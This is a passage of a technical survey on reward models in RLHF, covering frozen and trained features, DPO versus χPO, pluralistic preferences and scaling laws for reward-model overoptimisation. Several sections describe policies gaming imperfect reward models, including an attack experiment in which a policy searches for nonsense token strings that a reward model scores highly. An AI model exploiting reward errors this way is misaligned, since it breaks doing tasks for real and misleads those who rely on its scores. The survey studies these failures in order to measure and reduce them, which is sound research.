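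Freezing the network can reduce accuracy. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, used Gemma 2B to turn each response into 2,048 numbers and trained small models on them, including a network with under 0.6 million weights. They compared these with a Gemma 2B reward model trained with an adapter, using 500 to 10,000 preference comparisons. On prompts about harmlessness, both did equally well. On prompts about helpfulness, the adapter did better, and it benefited more from additional and more accurate labels. When labels were scarce or wrong about 45% of the time, the small models did as well or better.

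This is the usual trade-off between sampling error and approximation error, and it suggests that some aspects of helpfulness are hard to recover from the frozen features. But the labels came from another reward model, so the experiment measures how well each method recovers that model's scores, not people's preferences.

*Less is Enough* (2026) also reports that adapters consistently beat training only the last layer on subsets of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. For images with captions, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) obtained strong results with a linear layer on frozen features. What that layer learned depended on its depth in the network and on the training pairs. Models with similar benchmark scores could have different strengths.

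### When every weight moves

Write the learned reward as $r(y)=u\cdot h(y)$, where $h$ is the network's final feature vector and $u$ is the last layer. Suppose a developer takes one small gradient step on a comparison in which a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. The reward of some other response $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$h(z)\cdot\big[h(y^+)-h(y^-)\big]\;+\;\big(J(z)^\top u\big)\cdot\big([J(y^+)-J(y^-)]^\top u\big),$$

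where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the network's other weights. A frozen network has only the first term. The second term comes from the movement of the features. If $J$ hardly changes during training, the model is still linear in a larger set of features, as in the neural tangent kernel theory. If $J$ changes a lot, no fixed list of features describes the model.

Trained features also depend on the labels, which undermines pessimism. A large network can learn features that fit the noise in people's choices, and a confidence set computed from those features can then exclude the true reward.

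Splitting the data fixes this problem. A developer can train the whole network on half of the comparisons, freeze every layer but the last, and refit the last layer on the other half. The features then don't depend on the second half, so the linear theorem holds again, with a bound about $\sqrt2$ times larger. But the true reward still has to be linear in the features learned from the first half.

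### How a network can find a hidden direction

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, prove that training can produce suitable features in a simple setting. Each input $x$, which stands for a prompt and response together, is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. The true reward is

$$r^*(x)=\sigma^*(\theta^*\cdot x),$$

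where $\theta^*$ is an unknown direction and $\sigma^*$ is an unknown polynomial with an upper limit. The learner sees noisy numerical rewards $y$. Its network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, each of which measures $x$ along its own direction.

Training has two stages. First, gradient steps turn the neurons towards $\theta^*$. The learner then freezes their directions and fits the output weights by weighted ridge regression on fresh samples. The second stage therefore fits a linear model on learned features, much like the split-data procedure.

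The first stage is hard because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to $\theta^*$, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. How quickly the neurons improve depends on $\sigma^*$. For example, $\sigma^*(z)=-z^4+6z^2-3$ is uncorrelated with $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$ when $z$ is normally distributed. A learner that only correlates rewards with inputs gets its first useful signal from the fourth power, so it needs about $d^3$ samples, or 70 billion for $d=4{,}096$. The square of this reward is correlated with $z^2$, so a learner that uses the square needs only about $d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

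Weighting the samples by exponentiated reward gives the learner access to this square. Higuchi and colleagues weight each sample by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, the same exponential that turns a reward into a KL-regularised policy. The training signal is then roughly

$$y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+\frac{y^2}{\beta_1}+\frac{y^3}{2\beta_1^2}+\dots$$

They prove that if the neurons' response function is sensitive to the relevant power, a constant fraction of the neurons learn the hidden direction after about $\beta_1^2 d$ samples in this example. The temperature $\beta_1$ must be above a threshold that doesn't grow with $d$. If it is too low, a few misleading samples with high rewards can dominate, while a temperature much higher than necessary gives all samples nearly equal weight and weakens the useful signal.

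After the second stage, the developer deploys a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta_2}$. The deployment temperature $\beta_2$ can be lower than $\beta_1$. The loss relative to a target policy with temperature $\beta^*$ includes a term for the difference between $\beta_2$ and $\beta^*$, a term for extreme inputs that the proof cuts off, and a learning term. For a reward with an ordinary rounded peak, as in the example, the learning term is of order

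$$D\left[\beta_2^{-1.75}\left(\frac1N+\varepsilon\right)+\beta_2^{-1.375}\,T^{-1/4}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of second-stage samples, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error in the neurons' directions, and $D$ is a coverage factor.

A low deployment temperature amplifies every error in the learned reward. If $\beta_2$ is halved, keeping the last term the same takes about 45 times as many samples, even if $D$ doesn't grow. Higuchi and colleagues therefore permit only temperatures that keep the learning term below a chosen tolerance. If the target temperature is permitted, the developer can use it. Otherwise the best choice is the permitted temperature with the smallest loss from the other two terms. When sampling error determines the lowest permitted temperature, ten times as many samples reduce it by only about a third.

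This bound weights samples by their true rewards plus noise. If the weights come from an imperfect proxy reward instead, the bound can get much worse, depending on how many directions the network uses. With ten directions, halving $\beta_2$ could require 16,000 times as many samples. Higuchi and colleagues see this as one statistical cause of overoptimisation.

The theorem's setting is very different from training a language model on text. Its reward model learns from noisy scores and starts from random directions, while a real one learns from choices and starts from a pretrained network. The theorem's policy also reweights prompts and responses together, so it can raise its reward by favouring easy prompts, which an assistant can't do. Assuming that the reward depends on a single hidden direction is less restrictive than it sounds, because any linear reward depends on only one direction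 in feature space. But finding a direction among given coordinates is much easier than learning a concept like honesty from text. The theorem shows that gradient training can find features good enough for a regret bound, but it doesn't establish how many comparisons a language model would need.

### Rewards from features and rewards from token probabilities

If a fully trained reward model behaves roughly like a linear model on its pretrained features, the linear theory should predict which new responses the model judges correctly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) test such predictions in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the network's features, as InstructGPT's did. An implicit reward model, the kind DPO trains, uses the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Both can start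 from the same language model and use the same data and loss.

Their theory assumes that the features stay fixed during training. Under this assumption, training an explicit reward model on a comparison raises the score of any response whose features are more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's, regardless of its wording.

What an implicit model learns depends on the exact tokens in the training responses. Suppose every response is a single token and people prefer "Yes" to "No". The loss depends on $\log\pi(\text{Yes})-\log\pi(\text{No})$, in which the normalising constant cancels, so training changes only the output weights of those two tokens. The weights for "Sure" and "Nope" do not change, and their rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens remains at 50% in this setting, while an explicit model can generalise if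 its features separate agreement from disagreement.

They then ran experiments in which all the weights could change. In a small one, the responses were handwritten sentences agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Both the explicit and implicit models reached 100% accuracy on the original sentences. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance, because rewarding one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

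A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (maths solutions) | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
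| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models did better when the wording changed but the kind of task did not, as the fixed-feature theory predicts. This is good evidence that the theory applies at least partly to fully trained networks. The theory doesn't explain why implicit models were 10 points better on maths and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave that question unanswered.

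They also rule out the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model generated no valid routes, but it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model.

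The table gives much weaker evidence that the features capture the true reward. Paraphrasing or translating the responses mostly preserves their meaning, yet it lowered the explicit models' scores by almost 9 points. Models that were 97% accurate on maths were no better than chance on chat and code. Training found a function that agrees with the labels on pairs like those in the training data, but many functions do, and most of them aren't the true reward.

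### New tasks, styles and phrasings

Training a reward model on more comparisons of the same kind doesn't always help it judge unfamiliar ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives results for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models trained on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. The base models were the first and second generations of Gemma, each with about 2 billion weights.

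| Test pairs | Gemma 1, 40,000 | Gemma 1, 400,000 | Gemma 2, 40,000 | Gemma 2, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 68.8 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 59.9 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 37.3 | 38.0 | 50.7 | 51.4 |

Better pretrained features mattered far more than extra comparisons on the hard chat pairs. Ten times as much data added 0.7 points of accuracy for both base models, while switching to the newer base model added 13. The older model's 37% accuracy is well below chance, so it must have learned something that favors the wrong response on these pairs. The cause could be poor coverage, if such pairs are rare in the training data, or features that make the right distinction hard to express.

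A reward model that uses sparse, non-negative features did better in the same experiments. With 1,000 comparisons, it matched the RewardBench score that the ordinary model reached with 20,000. But on the hard chat pairs, the Gemma 1 version scored only 43.3% with 40,000 comparisons and 41.7% with 400,000.

One likely cause of such errors is that a reward model can do well in training while largely ignoring the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits each reward gap into the part the model would assign without knowing the prompt and the part the prompt adds. Bradley-Terry training increases the total gap without distinguishing between these parts. In one of the paper's datasets, the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs. A model that checks only which response is longer can fit this data with a gap of $\log 4\approx1.4$,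 and would be right on 80% of similar pairs but wrong whenever the shorter response is better.

Reward models also score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people instead of reusing prompts from other evaluations. It was also designed to be harder, so reliance on familiar prompts may explain only part of the drop.

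In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether reward models adapt to different preferences about style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles. For each answer, the models then wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In one task, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

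The best of 24 reward models ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. The highest rate of picking the right answer out of four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. That is no worse than the pairwise errors would suggest, because three independent comparisons, each with a 70% chance of being right, would all be right only 34% of the time. Zhou and Li, however, take the result as a sign that choosing among several answers is especially difficult.

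The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the answers the same way for all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank the four answers directly, was about as accurate but gave the same ranking for all three phrasings only 16% of the time. The benchmark also supports Razin and colleagues' main finding, since of two models built on the same Llama base, the explicit one ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.4%.

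Disagreement between people can't explain these errors, because each prompt makes clear what the user wants. However, language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li inspected only 20% of the tasks by hand. Some of the rankings counted as errors may therefore be reasonable.

### When one reward can't describe everyone

In ordinary preference data, people with different tastes often judge the same answers without saying what they want, so their choices may not reflect any single true reward. More data doesn't solve this problem, because maximum likelihood converges to the reward in the model class that best predicts people's choices, which is the true reward only if the assumptions hold.

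Suppose 70% of users prefer a concise answer to a detailed one by a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer the detailed answer by a gap of 4. The detailed answer has a higher average reward by $0.3\times4-0.7\times1=0.5$. But people choose the concise answer in $0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.018\approx51.7\%$ of comparisons, so the concise answer has a higher fitted reward by about 0.07.

In this case more data makes the result worse. With 100 comparisons, the detailed answer comes out ahead by chance about 37% of the time, so a learner who always gives the answer that is ahead loses about 0.32 on average. With 10,000 comparisons the learner almost always chooses the concise answer and loses 0.5. Pessimism doesn't help, because the confidence set shrinks around the wrong reward. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the model predicts the pooled choices perfectly.

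Choices can also be circular. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces these choices. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score. If only 10% of the comparisons are between A and C and the rest are split evenly, the best fit predicts that 71% of people prefer A to C, even though 70% prefer C to A. Which pairs people are shown therefore affects both the reward the model converges to and how quickly it converges.

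Learning a separate reward for each user avoids the problem of pooling. In the example with concise and detailed answers, giving each user the answer they prefer yields 0.7 more reward on average than always giving the detailed one. But each user provides few comparisons. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang models user $i$'s reward as $\lambda_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ contains $J$ learned features shared by all users, and assumes that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

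Comparisons from different users then help to determine the shared features. If a candidate feature map is wrong by $g(x,y)$, the resulting error in user $i$'s reward is $\lambda_i\cdot g$. Its average square over users is

$$\mathbb E_i\big[(\lambda_i\cdot g)^2\big]=g^\top G\,g,\qquad G=\mathbb E_i\big[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top\big].$$

If the users' weights span all $J$ dimensions, $G$ is invertible and every error in the features affects someone's choices. But if no user cares about humour, errors in a humour feature do not affect the data. Spanning 100 features takes at least 100 users with sufficiently different tastes.

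Kang's diversity condition is weaker than full spanning because it concerns only feature errors that would change some user's top-ranked response. When it holds, Kang's online and offline guarantees for a single reward extend to personalised rewards. In a simulation with 10 users, 10 shared features and 100 prompts per user, cumulative regret flattened within 200,000 rounds. That is about 200 comparisons for each user and prompt, far more than real users would provide.

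Kang uses the logarithmic lower bound to argue that diversity is necessary, but the theorem's other assumptions already guarantee diversity. As in Kang's analysis of a single reward, the uniform margin $\Delta$ means that candidates less than $\Delta/2$ apart everywhere recommend the same responses. Diversity can fail only if candidates become almost indistinguishable to all users while still recommending different responses. Because Kang also assumes that the class is compact, such candidates would eventually be less than $\Delta/2$ apart everywhere, so they would have to recommend the same responses. The lower bound therefore applies to no problem that meets the assumptions. Diversity may still be necessary under a weaker margin condition, but showing this would take a new proof.

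Kang cites some experiments in which personalised reward models beat a single shared reward and others in which the shared reward did as well or better.

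## Whether the policy stays where the reward model is accurate

A reward model with imperfect features will misjudge some responses. The cost depends on how often the trained policy gives them.

Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability 0.0001. The reward model overrates it by 1 and scores everything else correctly, so the reward error is $0.0001\times1^2=0.0001$. Training then raises the probability of this response and scales down the probabilities of all the others by the same factor.

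| New probability of the response | Average error | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (no change) | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2,500 |

The change-of-measure inequality holds with equality in the last row, since $\sqrt{2{,}500\times0.0001}=0.5$. The KL divergence of 3.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm) doesn't seem alarming. Best-of-N sampling with 134 draws has the same KL divergence but returns the overrated response at most 1.3% of the time.

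The KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself. In the last row, the overrated response is 5,000 times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the logarithm of 5,000 is only 8.5. If the response had been another 10,000 times rarer under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence would have only about doubled, while the coverage coefficient would have been 10,000 times larger.

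A KL penalty therefore penalizes a move to rare responses only lightly. With $\beta=0.11$, the penalty on the policy in the last row is 0.43, less than the 0.5 that the policy gains in learned reward. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength, $\tfrac12\beta(C-1)$, would be about 137.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If the penalty is $\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$, then under suitable conditions on $f$ the best policy satisfies

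$$r^*(x,y)=\beta f'(z)+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

For the KL divergence, $f(z)=z\log z$, and the formula gives DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log z$. For the chi-squared divergence, $f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2$, which would give $\beta z$. But a chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability all the way to zero, where the formula fails. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together, which prevents zeros and gives

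$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

Their algorithm, χPO, is DPO with $\beta\phi(z)$ in place of $\beta\log z$. It also clips the implied reward gaps to a fixed range.

The extra $z$ matters most for responses whose probability has grown a lot. A reward gap of 1 can multiply a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ under DPO, but can raise the ratio $z$ only to about $1+1/\beta$ under χPO. The next table gives the share of the overrated response from the opening example, assuming all other responses have equal learned rewards.

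| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.11 | 47% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 0.18% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.96% |

Even if the reward model were right and the rare response really were better by 1, the combined penalty would still hold it to these shares. The method gives up rare improvements to protect against rare mistakes, because the two can't be distinguished from the data.

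### A guarantee that needs only one well-covered policy

The main theorem of Huang, Zhan and colleagues assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R$, and that the reference policy wrote both responses in each of $n$ comparisons. The policy class $\Pi$ must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and the implied reward gaps must not exceed some $V$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once, the regret is at most of order

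$$Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C(\pi^*)+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The three terms have the same form as those for the chi-squared sampler, except that a statistical bound replaces the assumed reward error. The argument is new in that it works without a separate reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the policy from χPO exactly maximizes its own implied reward minus the combined penalty. The penalty therefore cancels the policy's own coverage from the bound, as it does for the sampler.

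Like the pessimistic bound for linear rewards, this one needs only single-policy coverage, while DPO's guarantee needs all-policy coverage. In a small example that illustrates the difference, there is one prompt and a thousand comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses with probability 0.0005 each, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has reward 0.5. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the learner considers both possibilities for which is which.

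With probability about 13.5%, neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does and $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives the bad rare response 96% of the time and loses 0.48 relative to the safe response. With the same wrong reward, χPO gives the bad response 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003.

DPO would do better here with a stronger penalty, losing only 0.03 at $\beta=0.15$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which the strong penalty does harm. On the combined problem, with constant probability, DPO's loss is at least of order $1/\log n$ for every $\beta$, while χPO's is of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a million comparisons, and ignoring constants, these rates are 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO.

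Numerically, the theorem's bound is no more useful for language models than the earlier ones. For an adapter with 10 million 16-bit weights, a million comparisons, $R=1$, $V=2$ and $C(\pi^*)=2$, its first term is about 220, even though the loss can't exceed 1. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which is unknown, as it did for the sampler.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any method, even one that only has to choose between two candidate preference models. To know that no other response is preferred to a given one, a learner needs data on the possible alternatives, which single-policy coverage doesn't guarantee.

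### Why a supervised loss isn't enough

A simpler remedy adds to DPO a supervised loss that trains the policy to keep the reference policy's responses likely. Its justification starts from pessimism, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value but is hard to compute for a language model. If the learner reverses the order, picking an unfavourable reward first and then the best policy for it, the problem becomes DPO plus the supervised loss.

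The reversal is valid if the class of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. The class in the two-reward example isn't convex, and there the order changes the result. A learner that picks the policy first must do well under both rewards, so it favours the safe response. If it picks the reward first, it must choose one of the two, and the best policy for either one favours a rare response. The supervised loss doesn't break the tie between the two rewards, because the reference policy gives both rare responses equally often.

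If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, that average would give all three responses a reward of 0.5. The corresponding policy would give the safe response more than 99% of the time. Linear rewards satisfy the convexity condition, so theorems for them can use the reversal. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually takes a larger network. The failure surprised Huang, Zhan and colleagues because XPO, the online method that adds nearly the same term with the opposite sign, has guarantees without convexity.

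### Summarisation with χPO and DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries. They started from a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
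| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the weak penalty, DPO collapsed and χPO didn't, as the theory predicts. But equal values of $\beta$ don't make the two penalties equally strong, and χPO's policies stayed closer to the reference policy. At DPO's usual setting (first row), the difference between the two methods is well within the noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$, but doesn't provide any that it outperforms a well-tuned DPO.

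After four passes over the comparisons, χPO did worse with the strong penalty than with the weak one, which doesn't fit the theory. Coverage can't explain this, because a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the data. Repeated training on the same comparisons may have caused some other kind of overfitting, which the theorem excludes by assuming an exact fit to a class of limited size.

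### The first systematic measurements

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights, served as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against these models with Best-of-N and with PPO, mostly using a policy with 1.2 billion weights.

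Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The true reward, relative to that policy, followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{Best-of-N}}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The Best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The PPO curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 draws, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

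They attribute most of the $b$ term to responses unlike the reward model's training data, the failure that coverage theory describes. Some of the shortfall in the $a$ term comes instead from noise in the reward model's score. If the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the score is noise. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

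Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their policies could move further before the true reward fell. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same test loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their sizes. That supports using reward error on the original distribution as one of the quantities that matter.

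A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the true reward, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Measurements on newer models

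*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues give one based on their 2026 experiments with a 70-billion-parameter labeller. The highest true reward that optimisation reaches grows like $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. This 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

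The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest reward model, a formula with $\log M$ instead of $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992. When the labeller sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, a third of the labels changed, and the $R^2$ of the fits fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

Their design also leaves out the most dangerous cases. For each test prompt, they drew 8,192 responses and either picked the best or reweighted them. A response with reference probability 0.0001 has only a 56% chance of appearing in such a pool, and one with probability $10^{-8}$ almost never appears. But a policy whose weights change can learn to produce either regularly. Aouad and colleagues propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

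Methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also describes how GPT-4-judged win rates change with $d$ under DPO and similar methods. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data ends.

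*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also shows that the KL divergence is an unreliable sign of overoptimisation. Pythia models trained with a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty drifted steadily away from the reference policy. At similar KL divergences, the model with 2.8 billion weights overoptimised severely, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion didn't immediately collapse. Training with a KL penalty was more stable, and the largest model moved only a small distance from the reference policy. This qualifies the earlier finding that the penalty only stops training early, because a run without a well-tuned penalty may never reach the good policies.

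### When very large errors aren't rare enough

The opening example limits the reward model's mistake to 1. Without a limit, KL regularisation can fail completely. Suppose the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1. Errors above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ responses. A policy that gives such responses one time in 100,000 raises its average score by about 15, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise its average score by at most 0.024.

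The main theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* relies on this mechanism. The extra score from a rare response can grow faster than the KL divergence needed to make that response more likely, so the learned reward can be arbitrarily high even when the KL divergence is tiny. But the chi-squared divergence is large in this example, because the coverage coefficient is about 100 million.

A model that reads a limited number of tokens has finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded, but the theorem still matters in practice if the scores are heavy-tailed up to very large values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tests for such tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, but were harder to classify on random strings of tokens.

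A direct search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average response, but Llama gave it a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about these reward models, though a sample of 16,000 is too small to test responses that occur once in a billion. The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that they probably aren't.

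Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=2$ it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, or 7.8 in the last row of the opening table. They assume that the chance of a reward more than $t$ from its average falls at least as fast as $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$. Normal tails correspond to $\theta=2$, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. For any policy, the gain in learned reward is then at most

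$$K\left(2^{1/\theta}\big(D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+c\big)^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

where $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. A limit on the Rényi divergence therefore also limits the learned reward, which a limit on the KL divergence can't do when tails are heavy.

The theorem bounds only how far the *learned* reward can rise, so a policy can satisfy the bound while its true reward falls. The bound is also loose when the policy has changed little, since it allows a gain of more than $2K$ even for a policy identical to the reference policy.

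The experiments are more informative about true reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model against a 0.5-billion-weight reward model, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. To create heavy tails, they raised the training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and levelled off.

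The comparison used $\beta=1$ for every order, however, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders were also stronger penalties. Raising rewards to the 8th power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, which makes any fixed KL penalty very weak by comparison. A fairer test would tune $\beta$ separately for each penalty.

Another experiment used an attack to create the heavy tails. It fed the policy's token IDs directly, without the prompt, into a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the policy could search for nonsense that scored well. An independent reward model's score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. So an optimiser can find extreme scores in a modern reward model that ordinary sampling would miss, at least under these artificial conditions.

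### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

A developer can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses instead of restricting the policy. In the opening example, only one in 5,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy compares the overrated response with a different one. Once the trained policy gives the overrated response half the time, half of the pairs sampled from it make such a comparison. If all the responses are equally good, about 100 of these comparisons are enough to reveal the mistake. Getting them takes about 200 pairs from the trained policy, or about 500,000 from the reference policy.

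Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model repeatedly. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward is

$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

Going from one reward model to two adds $0.69\,bd$ to the predicted reward, and so does going from two to four. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large $k$, because the predicted reward grows without limit as $k$ increases.

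*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests the approach in simulations with a reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank with each iteration as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement began to level off after three iterations and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each iteration from the original policy was the most robust option, though it limited how far the policy could improve. A policy that continues from the previous iteration keeps any faults it learned from the earlier reward model, and training with the next reward model has to correct them.

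In the *Chasing the Tail* experiment from the background section, comparisons of the policy's own responses led to a higher win rate than comparisons of a stronger model's responses, and a mixture led to the highest. The gain from mixing makes sense because comparisons of the policy's own responses can't include good responses that it never writes. Training makes responses that the reward model overrates more common, so fresh comparisons quickly reveal those errors. But it makes underrated responses rarer, so those errors can survive every iteration.

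New comparisons also correct only the errors that people notice. If labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more labels will confirm the mistake. Simulations can't reveal this problem, because they define the judge's scores as the true reward.

### How fast the true reward falls

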